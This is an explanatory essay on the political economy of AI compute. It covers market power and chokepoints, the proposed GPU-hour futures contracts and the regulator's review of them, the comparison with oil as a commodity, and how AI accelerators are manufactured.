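# The Political Economy of AI Compute: Chips, Data Centres and Access

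## What AI compute is and how political economy studies it

Compute is the capacity to run the calculations on which artificial intelligence (AI) depends. It consists of specialised chips and the software, networks, buildings and electricity needed to use them. Companies that develop AI buy or rent compute on a scale with few peacetime precedents. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, wrote in June 2026 that the biggest American technology companies would spend some $670 billion on computing clusters that year, about 2 per cent of the country's GDP. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Political economists who study compute ask how this capacity comes to exist, who controls it, and on what terms everyone else may use it.

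### What the word covers

"Compute" has three meanings in ordinary use, and switching between them causes much confusion. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, distinguishes them in a 2023 primer, *Computational Power and AI*, by Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West. The word can mean a number of calculations, as when an engineer states how much compute went into a model; hardware, chiefly chips; or the whole stack of hardware and software. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) also includes networking and storage.

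Engineers count calculations in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second measures speed, and the same total can be reached slowly with few chips or quickly with many. If a model needs 10^25 operations, a chip that sustains 10^15 per second would take 10^10 seconds, or a little over 300 years. Ten thousand such chips would finish in about twelve days, provided that none of them stood idle waiting for data from the others. Networks and buildings therefore matter as well as chips. Processors without a grid connection count as compute in the hardware sense but cannot be used, so political economists generally need the widest sense of the word.

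Developers use compute to train models and to run them. In training, they adjust a model's internal numbers against huge quantities of data until it performs well. Running the finished model, called inference, happens every time someone asks it a question. The AI Now Institute cited estimates of between $500,000 and $4.6 million for the final training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and probably more than $100 million for GPT-4, including trial runs. These figures are dated, but a single answer still costs very little compared with training, although hundreds of millions of answers can cost more than the training did. Training is a bounded project that needs many chips working closely together, while inference continues for as long as people use the product, and a company can spread it over many sites.

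Renting an hour of AI computing depends on a long supply chain. Mining companies and refiners supply minerals such as gallium. Companies such as Nvidia design the AI accelerator, a chip built for AI's calculations and usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Most designers own no factories, so a foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures the processor for them. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Other firms produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor, and advanced packaging joins the two into a working accelerator. Server makers then build accelerators into racks, and a data centre provides the racks with power, cooling and connections. The data centre's owner may be a hyperscaler, meaning a very large cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google,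 or a neocloud, a newer company whose main business is renting out accelerators. Customers rent by the GPU-hour or pay to use a model without dealing with the chip.

### Power over a market

Political economy is the study of how power and institutions shape production and distribution. Political economists studying a data centre ask who lent the money for it, who had to approve the shipment of its chips, and who is still waiting for access. The AI Now primer was an early attempt to apply such questions to compute as a whole. Its thesis was that computing infrastructure affects who can build AI, what kind of AI they build and who profits. Most of the tools for this work have since come from industrial economics, international political economy and critical infrastructure studies.

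Industrial economists start with the firm and its market power, which is its ability to hold prices well above cost without losing its customers to competitors. The income this brings is a rent, meaning income beyond what is needed to keep a resource in use. In compute, the scarce resource may be a chip design, a slot on a foundry's production line, or a site that already has a grid connection. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how control of such resources reinforces itself. Fixed costs favour firms that can fund large projects themselves or reserve capacity years ahead. Compute enables better models, which attract customers, and the revenue pays for more building. This cycle continues only as long as extra compute yields models that people will pay for.

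Compute also passes through several firms before anybody uses it, and economists have known since Joseph Spengler's work in 1950 that a chain of monopolies produces worse results than a single one. Suppose that customers will buy 100 minus *p* units at a price of *p*, and that each unit costs 20 to make. A monopolist that owns the whole chain maximises its profit by charging 60, and sells 40 units. If a monopoly chipmaker instead sells to a monopoly cloud company, the chipmaker charges 60, the cloud company adds its own margin and charges 80, and customers buy only 20 units. The two firms together earn 1,200, compared with 1,600 for the single firm.

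A merger between firms at different stages of the supply chain can lower prices, but it can also give the merged firm a motive for foreclosure, which means denying an input to rivals. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, takes this idea from the economists Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole and applies it to AI, arguing that whoever controls an input that no one else can supply has leverage over every product that requires it. For example, a cloud company might rent accelerators to AI developers and also sell its own model. If it turns a rival developer away, it loses rental income but may win customers for its model. Whether the gain exceeds the loss depends on how easily the rival can rent elsewhere, which has to be established for a particular market at a particular time.

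The same caution applies to figures on concentration. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a high market share does not by itself establish market power, since it may come from an efficient firm winning customers. Akimitsu responds by defining each market as a single production step for which buyers have few or no substitutes. This seems right for EUV machines but less obviously right for cloud services, since customers can switch providers, though at some cost.

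### Power between states

When supplier and buyer are in different countries, a refusal to sell can become a tool of foreign policy. The economist Albert Hirschman explained why in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). The book "sank like a stone", as the economist Barry Eichengreen recalled in March 2026, but has lately come back into use. Both countries gain from trade, so each can hurt the other by stopping it, and the one that would be hurt less has power over the other. If trade between two countries makes up 40 per cent of the small one's exports and 2 per cent of the large one's, stopping it would hurt the small country far more. A large state can therefore steer its trade towards smaller partners, let them come to depend on it, and then extract political concessions. Hirschman called this the influence effect. By his own account, he also introduced the sum of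 squared market shares in 1945, a measure of concentration that antitrust authorities now call the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index.

Hirschman reasoned mostly about pairs of countries, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman thought were too small a unit. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) starts from the observation that global economic networks tend to grow hubs, because newcomers attach themselves to whichever node already has the most connections. Its main example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send one another payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly for fear of depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. It linked about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Although nobody designed SWIFT as a weapon, a state with authority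 over such a hub gains powers that no bilateral trade relation would give it, and the paper's title refers to this. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

Farrell and Newman distinguish two such powers. The chokepoint effect is the ability to cut others off from the hub or penalise them for using it. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch every inmate, is the ability to gather information from whatever passes through the hub. To have either power, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and suitable laws and agencies. For example, American agencies collected enormous amounts of intelligence from internet traffic that crossed the United States, but the US government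 had no institutions for ordering its internet companies to cut other countries off. The European Union had SWIFT's headquarters on its own territory, near Brussels, but could direct the service only when its member states agreed unanimously on sanctions.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who made interdependence a subject of study in international relations, took an older and more hopeful view. They expected networks to have several hubs and asymmetries to shrink as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs become entrenched, at least in the short and medium term. But they concede that in the long term, using a chokepoint can begin to weaken it, because states that fear being cut off look for ways around it. In their example, after the United States excluded the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE from its supply chains, the Chinese government began a major reconsideration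 of its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

*The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) calls compute almost a textbook case of both the chokepoint and panopticon effects. This is persuasive for the chokepoint effect, since a few companies in a few jurisdictions make things that others cannot yet make. The panopticon effect applies less clearly to purchased chips. A bank that uses SWIFT sends every instruction through it, whereas a company that buys an accelerator outright can run it without reporting each calculation to the manufacturer. Rented compute is much more like SWIFT, so surveillance through compute depends mainly on who rents and from whom. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drawing on work by Girish Sastry and colleagues, describes cloud providers as potential record keepers, verifiers and enforcers of regulation. It adds that a provider able to enforce an export control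 could equally monitor fair use of a shared public resource.

### Power built into things

Critical infrastructure studies, which grew out of sociology and the study of science and technology, examines how large technical systems come to organise the lives of people who did not choose them. Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder argued in 1996 that infrastructure is a relation between a technical system and the practices around it. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, turns this into three tests. Even a large system counts as infrastructure only when others organise their work around it, they cannot take part without access to it, and replacing it would cause serious disruption.

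Infrastructure in this sense can steer research as well as commerce. The AI Now primer uses the computer scientist Sara Hooker's concept of the "hardware lottery", in which a research idea may win because it suits the available hardware. Neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, made little progress for years until suitable hardware became available. Cloud companies that have already bought vast numbers of GPUs have good reason to favour methods that keep them in use. This influence is hard to see from prices alone, because the alternatives that lost never reached a market.

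Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) present the most combative version of this approach in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*. They use "Project of AI" to mean the joint effort of financiers and technology companies to build AI systems and, through them, a lasting network of wealth and influence. Their framework is material political economy, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's term for how political and economic arrangements take physical form in particular places. Once built, a data centre holds in place the contracts, loans and dependencies that produced it. In their account, partners even use chips and access to data centres as a kind of currency, outside the rules that govern money.

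Vertesi and colleagues argue that much criticism of AI works as a decoy, drawing attention away from this network and sometimes strengthening it. They describe five decoys. Disputes over what AI "really" is keep the term vague enough to attract funding to almost anything. Talk of inevitability makes each new data centre look like a step that someone had to take. Debate over which jobs AI will disrupt hides the reorganisation of companies and capital. A preoccupation with safety, especially the risk of human extinction, presents the companies as the natural guardians against a danger they are creating. The last decoy is regulation, which incumbents may welcome if they help to write it, as railway magnates once did. Vertesi and colleagues make an exception for the European Union's Digital Markets Act because it regulates the position of dominant companies as well as their products.

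The paper is right that one can audit a model for bias without learning who owns the machines it runs on. But its general claim about criticism is hard to test. The paper is a conceptual synthesis and does not measure whether attention to safety or bias has reduced attention to ownership. It is also unclear what would count against the thesis, since the decoys include those that well-meaning opponents create unintentionally. Vertesi and colleagues also give little weight to what AI systems can do, which seems a mistake even on their own terms. Capability is a large part of why customers pay for compute and why governments care who has it, so a theory of the network's power needs to account for it.

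### The question

All three approaches reject or complicate the common description of compute as a resource like any other. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* likens it to oil and to steel production capacity, and notes that others regard it as an abundant global commodity that no one could usefully control. Farrell and Newman offer a way to decide between these views. They say their theory is unlikely to apply where a market has many suppliers and needs no shared network infrastructure, because there is no hub for a state to seize. If GPU-hours are readily interchangeable, a buyer needs to know little beyond price and quantity, and analysing hubs and foreclosure adds little. If they are not, a buyer with money may still go without, and needs to know who can refuse to sell and which government can order the refusal. Treating compute as a system rather than a commodity may reveal different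 things about a lithography machine than about an hour on a rented GPU.

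## Is compute a commodity? The oil comparison and the market in GPU-hours

Compute looks most like an ordinary good when someone rents a GPU by the hour, and during 2026 several exchanges prepared to trade GPU-hours much as they trade oil. The best-known plan came from CME Group, whose New York exchange already hosts trading in crude oil futures. In May, FX News Group's *CME Group, Silicon Data collaborate to launch compute futures* quoted CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, calling compute "the new oil of the 21st century". Security analysts also compare compute to oil, but they are thinking of a government's ability to cut off an enemy's supply rather than the open market that interests exchanges, where anyone with money can buy a barrel at a published price.

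### Oil as a weapon and oil as a market

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) compares compute to oil and steel capacity because all three are useful, scarce, concentrated and controllable. Usefulness is the easiest of these to show. Compute is by far the largest expense of AI companies, and OpenAI reportedly spends nearly ten times as much on it as on salaries. For over a decade, models trained with more compute have tended to do better on tests. The Second World War provides a precedent for control, as the United States embargoed oil to Japan, and both Japan and Germany fought with too little of it. IAPS argues that the production of advanced chips is even more concentrated than oil production, and that American export controls have already shown that a government can restrict access to these chips, though imperfectly.

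The rising price of GPUs shows how badly companies want the newest chips, but it doesn't show that calculations have become scarcer. IAPS points out that a flagship Nvidia GPU costs three times as much, after inflation, as one did five years earlier. But the new GPU also does far more calculations than the old one, whereas a barrel of oil does about the same work as it did five years ago.

Better algorithms might also make compute matter less. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched GPT-4 with a model that cost roughly a tenth as much to train. IAPS replies that developers spend such savings on larger models and more users, so total demand for compute keeps rising. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution went further and argued that scarcity was making Chinese companies more inventive. IAPS answers that if having less compute were an advantage, governments would tax imports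 of AI chips and companies would be selling theirs off. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out that a country denied chips will lose less than the country denying them had hoped.

Two of the four properties, concentration and controllability, are a problem for anyone who wants to trade compute on an exchange. If a few suppliers can turn a customer away, being willing to pay the going price is not enough to get compute. The security argument could therefore be correct even if compute is not a commodity in the sense that matters to CME.

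CME's own argument is that futures help companies manage risk. A futures contract fixes today the price of something at a later date. A lab worried about rising compute prices can buy one, and a cloud company worried about falling prices can sell one. Each gives up a possible gain to avoid a possible loss. Lenders who have accepted GPUs as collateral could use the same contracts to protect themselves against a fall in the chips' value. In its August announcement, CME Group (2026) also promised a public reference price. Silicon Data, a start-up run by Carmen Li, supplies CME's prices. Li said in the announcement that two companies buying identical GPU capacity could pay "wildly different prices" without knowing which had the better deal. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended improving the financial market for compute, to help start-ups and academics get large amounts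 of it.

### The contracts and the delay

CME planned two contracts, one for rentals of Nvidia's H100 chip and one for the newer B200. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* says each contract covers 730 GPU-hours and traders could take positions up to 36 months ahead. One GPU running continuously for an average month provides 730 hours (365 × 24 ÷ 12). A one-cent change in the hourly price changes a contract's value by $7.30.

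The contracts settle in cash. When one expires, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and Silicon Data's index, and neither side delivers any GPU time. The index tracks the price of on-demand rentals, meaning capacity rented by the hour without a long commitment. It covers neoclouds but not hyperscalers.

Trading was to begin on 5 October 2026. On 21 September, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, told CME that the contracts raised new or complex issues and extended its review by 45 days to 9 November. The Chinese financial news site 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) reported that decision. 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), citing the Financial Times and The Information, reports that CME agreed on 4 November to the CFTC's request for another 60 days, on condition that no other regulated exchange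 list a similar contract in the meantime. Trading therefore cannot start before early 2027. Traders prefer exchanges where others already trade, so the first exchange to open may keep most of the business.

It has plenty of competitors, including one that is already open.

| Exchange | Source of prices | What the contracts cover | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME | Silicon Data | H100 and B200 rentals | Under review until at least early 2027 |
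| ICE | Ornn | GPU rentals | Announced May 2026 |
| ICE | NATIVX | Computing and connectivity, adjusted for energy use | Announced July 2026 |
| Architect | Ornn | GPUs from several makers | Announced May 2026 |
| Nodal Exchange | Compute Desk | Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations | Announced September 2026 |
| Kalshi | Ornn | B200, H200 and A100 rentals | Launched July 2026 |

ICE, or Intercontinental Exchange, owns the New York Stock Exchange. Its second design is the odd one out, because it starts from energy use instead of a particular chip, as Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* explains. Kalshi is a prediction market under the CFTC's supervision, which is why Duffy questioned the length of CME's review, as Bautzer reported in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (2026). Shanghai's city government has also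 listed compute futures among its ambitions, according to Kutler (2026), in *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?*

### Whether one GPU-hour is as good as another

The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), published on 21 August, calls compute a "scarce, capital-intensive commodity". It later gives the regulator's preliminary view that compute may lack the fungibility, standardisation and enough trading that goods underlying futures normally have. The two passages are compatible because American law also counts services as commodities, while the economic test is narrower. The request proposes no new rules, as the law firm Willkie (2026) noted, and consists mainly of questions. The CFTC received more than 100 replies, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026).

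A good is fungible if any unit can replace any other. The CFTC understands that the price of compute varies dramatically with the provider, the region and the form of contract, so an exchange would have to specify all three before it could treat two GPU-hours as interchangeable. Even then, the hardware might perform differently. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the performance listed on a chip's data sheet from what a customer gets. The two can differ because chips in a cluster wait for one another, slow down when they overheat, and break. At a site in Shanghai, ratings based on measurement differed from those based on data sheets by 74 per cent for AMD's MI300X and 31 per cent for Huawei's Ascend 910B.

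These figures should be treated with some caution, since the researchers are promoting their own measuring unit and concede that outsiders cannot reproduce the measured ratings from data sheets. Their finding that the term "standard compute unit" has at least five different public meanings may be better evidence. One of these comes from CME and Silicon Data, whose plan in May defined the unit as one H100 running for an hour at a stated numerical precision, with fixed coefficients for converting other chips. The final contracts instead name a single chip each.

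A contract that names a specific chip avoids the conversion problem, but the chip can become obsolete before the contract ends. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, puts the interval between Nvidia's chip generations at 18 to 24 months, so at least one new generation would arrive during a 36-month contract. Oil contracts do not have this problem, because the discovery of a better grade of crude does not make existing grades obsolete.

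Customers also use the same hour very differently. *Agora* (2025) found that workloads on identical hardware, billed at a single hourly rate, differed by a factor of up to 45 in their use of particular resources. This matters more for the seller's costs than for fungibility, since a buyer who uses little of a chip has still received the hour.

Oil is not uniform either. Xing points out that crude from Texas, the North Sea and Dubai differs in quality, and that the futures market works anyway because traders have agreed on grades. Traders could probably do the same with GPUs for some customers, but whether GPU-hours are fungible depends on the buyer. A company that answers users' questions with a small model may be content with any H100 at the right price. A developer training a large model can't replace a thousand H100s in one place with a thousand scattered across ten data centres.

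Some participants would rather trade the output, which is measured in tokens, the pieces of text that language models process and developers charge for by the million. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) reported that the Center proposed contracts on token prices as well as on GPU rentals. Xing proposes a "standard inference token", which any model could supply if it scored at least as well as GPT-4 Turbo did in January 2024 on three tests. Xing considers tokens of equal capability interchangeable, yet observes that providers' prices for them can differ more than tenfold. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if customers regarded the tokens as equivalent, the expensive providers would lose their business, unless poor information or the cost of switching kept customers from leaving. More likely, a test score leaves out much of what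 customers pay for, such as speed and reliability.

### An hour that nobody can store

Storage is what ties the futures price of oil to its price today. The standard formula is:

F = S · exp((r + u − y)T)

Here F is the futures price and S is the spot price, which buyers pay for immediate delivery. T is the time to delivery in years, r is the annual interest rate, and u is the annual cost of storage as a share of the price. The convenience yield, y, is the benefit of having the good at hand. For example, a refinery with full tanks can keep running during a shortage. The exponential function, exp, compounds these rates continuously. Analysts sometimes merge these rates into a single net cost of carry, as in *Hierarchical Graph Learning for Calendar Spread Strategies in Commodity Futures Markets* (2026).

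The formula holds because traders can profit when prices depart from it. Suppose that oil costs $70 a barrel, interest is 4 per cent a year, storage costs 3 per cent a year and the convenience yield is zero. The six-month futures price should be $72.49. If it is $76, a trader can borrow $70, buy a barrel, sell a futures contract, store the barrel for six months and deliver it, for a profit of about $3.50. As more traders do this, they push the spot price up and the futures price down until the profit disappears. When oil is short and refineries value their stocks highly, the futures price can fall below the spot price. With a convenience yield of 10 per cent, the futures price in this example would be $68.96.

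Nobody can make this trade with GPU-hours, because they can't be stored. A trader could buy a GPU and keep it, but it would still provide only one GPU-hour per hour, and any unused hours from January would be lost by March. The storage cost u therefore has no finite value, and today's rental price no longer limits the futures price. The futures price is instead the rental price that traders expect, plus or minus a premium for bearing the risk. If their expectations are wrong, nobody can profit from correcting them by trading stored GPU-hours.

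Being hard to store need not disqualify compute as a commodity, since electricity is also hard to store in large quantities and is traded as one. The CFTC raises this precedent in a footnote. Xing calls electricity the closest relative of AI tokens and traces its markets to the 1990s, when Nord Pool opened in Scandinavia and American regional markets followed. Futures came later, and power companies and their customers now rely on them. But because the market has no stocks to draw on, spot prices for electricity have at times exceeded 100 times their normal level.

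Electricity shows that a commodity market can work without storage, but such a market needs a uniform product and a central operator. A kilowatt-hour is the same whoever generates it, and the organisation that runs the grid decides which plants will operate. In many markets it also publishes a price for every location. *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026) models how a similar system could work for AI. The price of a request to an AI system in a given region would have three parts: the local price of the energy it uses, a charge if the data centre has reached its power limit, and a charge for GPU time if GPUs are scarce. The same request would cost different amounts in different places, and everyone could see why. Compute has no such operator. Governments and grid companies had to build the electricity market before anyone could trade on it, so the example offers little support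 for the idea that compute is already a commodity.

### Private prices and powerful sellers

The CFTC's most serious doubt is about the price data. It understands that most spending on compute is under private agreements between two companies, which seldom disclose what they paid. It asks whether it should permit contracts that settle on data it may be unable to observe or verify. Kutler quotes Ty Greenberg of the compliance company Caffrey.AI, who says that no law requires anyone to report compute deals, so there is no public record from which to calculate an index.

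CME's index tracks on-demand prices, which are the most visible part of the market but may not be the most important. Smalera argued in *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI’s exposure may be different* (2026) that the best-known private AI companies had avoided hourly prices years earlier by signing long contracts. On-demand prices are also a poor guide to what compute costs when there is none left to rent, and in early 2026 many other buyers could not rent on demand at any price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes on-demand capacity as sold out for every type of GPU, while the price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

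A thin market is also cheap to manipulate. A trader who has bought 10,000 contracts, or 7.3 million GPU-hours, gains $730,000 if the index rises by ten cents. Renting a few hundred GPUs at inflated prices on the days when the index is calculated might cost much less. A cloud company would not need to rent anything because, as the CFTC notes, it could raise its own posted rate or move capacity away from the marketplaces that feed the index.

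金融界 cites two critics who are concerned about manipulation. Andrawes Bahou, chief executive of Compute Desk, warned that indices built on short-term rentals would very probably attract it, because they rest on few transactions and take little money to move. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, thinks compute futures are useful in principle but worries that related companies could trade with one another to create an impression of demand. By contrast, the trading entrepreneur Don Wilson told a CFTC advisory committee that Silicon Data's indices draw on numerous neoclouds and are hard to manipulate, and that a long consultation was a mistake. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that without US compute futures, price discovery may move to scattered or offshore platforms. Ornn asked the CFTC to apply existing law flexibly, as Lai reported in *Ornn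 AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives* (2026).

Many of these people have a stake in the answer. Bahou's company supplies the index for the rival contracts at Nodal Exchange, and Andreessen Horowitz led a funding round for Ornn. Wilson's trading firm, DRW, has invested in Silicon Data and intends to trade the contracts. Wilson also co-founded Compute Exchange, a marketplace whose transactions feed the index. The marketplace's chief executive is Carmen Li of Silicon Data. CME's venture arm has also invested in Silicon Data. These ties give the CFTC's question about who can influence the reference price practical importance, though they don't prove that the index is unsound.

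Supporters of a futures market have a good answer to the general complaint about secrecy. They argue that the market would help reduce it. Oil benchmarks also rest on a limited number of deals, which private agencies collect and publish. But a futures market produces good public prices only if the index used to settle its contracts is already reasonably good.

The CFTC raises a related concern that dominant companies may have enough pricing power to manipulate the market or give some customers better terms than others. The index leaves out hyperscalers, and Wilson counts it as a strength that it does not depend on a few of them. But if a hyperscaler released a large block of spare GPUs, neoclouds would have to cut their prices too. Nvidia supplies both hyperscalers and neoclouds, and Xing likens its influence on GPU prices to that of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, on oil prices.

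That comparison can also support the other side, because oil futures have traded alongside OPEC for decades. Traders can tolerate a powerful seller whose decisions change the actual supply, because supply is what they are betting on. It is a bigger problem if someone can move the settlement price without changing supply. For that risk, the amount of trading behind the index probably matters more than the number of companies selling GPUs.

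### What a hedge would pay

A hypothetical example shows what the contracts could and could not do. A lab will need 1,000 GPUs for three months, so it buys 3,000 contracts, 1,000 for each month, covering 2.19 million GPU-hours in total. By the time the work begins, the index has risen by $0.60 an hour, but the lab's supplier has raised its price by $1.00.

The lab must pay an extra $2.19 million for its compute. Its contracts pay $1.314 million (2.19 million GPU-hours × $0.60), which leaves $876,000, or 40 per cent of the increase, uncovered. Traders call this mismatch basis risk. It arises because the index measures on-demand rentals from neoclouds, while the lab may be renting a large cluster under a longer contract.

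If the lab's price always rose by $1.00 when the index rose by $0.60, it could simply buy more contracts, and 5,000 of them would have covered the whole increase. In practice the relation is looser. The hedge that reduces risk most is

h = ρ · σ_S / σ_F

where h is the number of GPU-hours to hedge for each one needed, ρ is the correlation between changes in the lab's price and in the futures price, and σ_S and σ_F are the standard deviations of those changes. The best hedge then removes a share ρ² of the variance in the lab's costs. Xing works out that a correlation of 0.85 would remove about 72 per cent. Variance is a squared quantity, however, so the typical size of the remaining swings would still be about half of what it was. Nobody yet knows the correlation between CME's index and what a large lab pays. Xing's simulations, in which futures cut the volatility of companies' costs by 62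 to 78 per cent, use invented price paths for tokens.

The contracts also deliver no chips. Holders of CME's crude oil futures can take delivery of oil in Oklahoma, which keeps the futures price close to the price of physical oil. The CFTC expects most compute contracts to settle in cash, at least initially, because compute is difficult to deliver. If the lab's supplier has nothing to rent, the lab will collect its $1.314 million and still have nowhere to train its model. Futures can protect the lab from a high price but not from a supplier's refusal to sell, which is the danger IAPS has in mind.

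### Oil was never only a commodity

All these tests rest on the assumption that oil itself is a straightforward commodity. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell gave reasons to doubt this in *Carbon Democracy* (2011), a history of how coal and oil shaped modern politics. Very large numbers of miners dug coal, which then travelled along a few railways and canals. By stopping work together, miners, railwaymen and dockers could bring an industrial country to a halt, and in Mitchell's account they used this power to win the vote and social insurance. Oil needed fewer workers, who stayed above ground where managers could watch them. It moved through pipelines and in tankers that could change course if a port closed. The switch from coal to oil thus weakened organised labour, and some of the governments and companies behind it wanted that result.

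Mitchell also argues that for much of the twentieth century, the large oil companies feared having too much oil. They agreed to limit production and delayed developing Middle Eastern fields that they held under long concessions, which invite comparison with today's sovereign AI contracts. If this is right, the companies partly created the scarcity that makes oil look like a natural strategic resource. When someone cites high GPU prices as proof that compute is scarce, the same question arises of whether suppliers helped create the scarcity.

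For decades, the major oil companies moved most internationally traded crude between their own subsidiaries at prices they posted themselves, although CME describes oil as having evolved from spot trading into a global derivatives market. Crude oil futures began trading in New York only in 1983, after governments in the producing countries had taken over most of the concessions and broken up the companies' system. With its private contracts, posted rates and few large sellers, compute today looks more like oil in 1960 than oil now.

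Mitchell's explanation of democracy is open to dispute, since many coal-mining countries did not become democratic. His book is compatible with the claim that people can index and hedge the price of compute, as they already do with oil despite its politics. But it is evidence against the further claim that a futures market would make compute an ordinary good. Crude oil has had a futures market for more than forty years, and governments have continued to embargo it.

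## How an AI chip is made and why so few firms can make one

Companies in at least four countries work on Nvidia's B200, the newer of the two chips in CME's planned contracts, before anyone can rent it. The B200 consists of eight stacks of memory and two processors, which Nvidia connects so closely that software treats them as one. Nvidia's more recent Rubin chips are made the same way, with a newer generation of memory. Many companies can assemble the finished servers, but most of the earlier steps have one to three serious suppliers.

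| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Engineers' work and licensed circuit blocks | A description of the circuits | Nvidia, AMD, the largest cloud companies, some start-ups |
| Design software | That description and the foundry's rules | A checked layout, ready to manufacture | Chiefly Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens |
| EUV lithography | Lasers, tin and very precise mirrors | Machines that print the finest patterns | ASML |
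| Foundry production | Blank silicon wafers and the layout | Wafers of finished processors | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind |
| High-bandwidth memory | Wafers of memory chips | Stacks of memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging | Processors and memory stacks | A working accelerator | Chiefly TSMC |
| Server assembly | Accelerators, ordinary processors, networking, cooling | A rack for a data centre | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others |

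### From a design to a rack

Designing a chip like the B200 takes thousands of engineers, several years and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. Chip generations are so close together that a newcomer has to pay for its second chip before it knows whether the first will sell.

The B200 has 208 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. No one could arrange that many by hand, so design software places and connects them, then checks that the result will work. The software needs a detailed description of what a particular foundry's machines can print, which the foundry supplies as a design kit. A new software company would therefore need the foundry's cooperation, as well as customers willing to risk an expensive chip on an unproven tool. Designers also become tied to a foundry, because a layout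 made for TSMC needs extensive rework before Samsung can manufacture it.

ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines cost roughly $200 million each. Nikon and Canon, the two other large lithography companies, have never brought one to market. Inside the machine, a laser hits some 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. It can expose only about 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, which is why Nvidia built the B200 from two processors instead of a single huge one.

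At the foundry, TSMC takes about three months to process a wafer, coating, exposing and etching it layer by layer in hundreds of steps. TSMC's management said in 2024 that 99 per cent of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. A new foundry can buy many of the same machines, but it must also learn to run them so that most of the chips work.

Memory makers produce HBM by thinning memory chips, stacking eight or more of them and connecting them vertically. The stacks have to be fast because a processor does no useful work while it waits for data. Unlike Nvidia, the three memory makers design and manufacture their own chips, so a newcomer has to master both at once.

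Packaging places the processors and the memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. Specialist companies such as ASE and Amkor package most ordinary chips, but the OECD finds that TSMC, Samsung and Intel increasingly package advanced ones themselves. Mistakes are expensive because one bad connection can ruin everything already on the base. If ten components each go on correctly 99 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of the accelerators will work, but if each goes on correctly 97 per cent of the time, only about 74 per cent will.

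Server makers then put 72 of these accelerators into a liquid-cooled rack that draws about as much power as a hundred homes. This takes skill and a lot of working capital, but several companies can do it and they compete hard. Their main worry is the supply of accelerators.

### What keeps newcomers out

Fixed cost is the most visible barrier. Intel reportedly invested $32 billion before it began large-scale production of its most advanced chips in the United States. If a company writes off a plant of that price over five years and processes 500,000 wafers a year, the plant adds $12,800 to the cost of each wafer. At half that volume, it adds $25,600. A government can pay for the building, as several now do, but the plant still needs enough orders to keep it busy.

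Money alone doesn't buy experience, which foundries gain by making chips in large numbers. A simple model of the share of chips that work, called the yield, is

Y = exp(−A · D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. Each of the B200's processors covers about 8 square centimetres, and roughly 64 of that size fit on a wafer. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 45 per cent and the foundry gets about 29 good processors. With 0.2 defects, the yield falls to 20 per cent and it gets 13. A foundry that charges the same for each wafer is then asking its customers to pay more than twice as much per working chip. Designers can soften this by switching off faulty parts of a chip and selling the rest, but the advantage of a low defect rate remains large.

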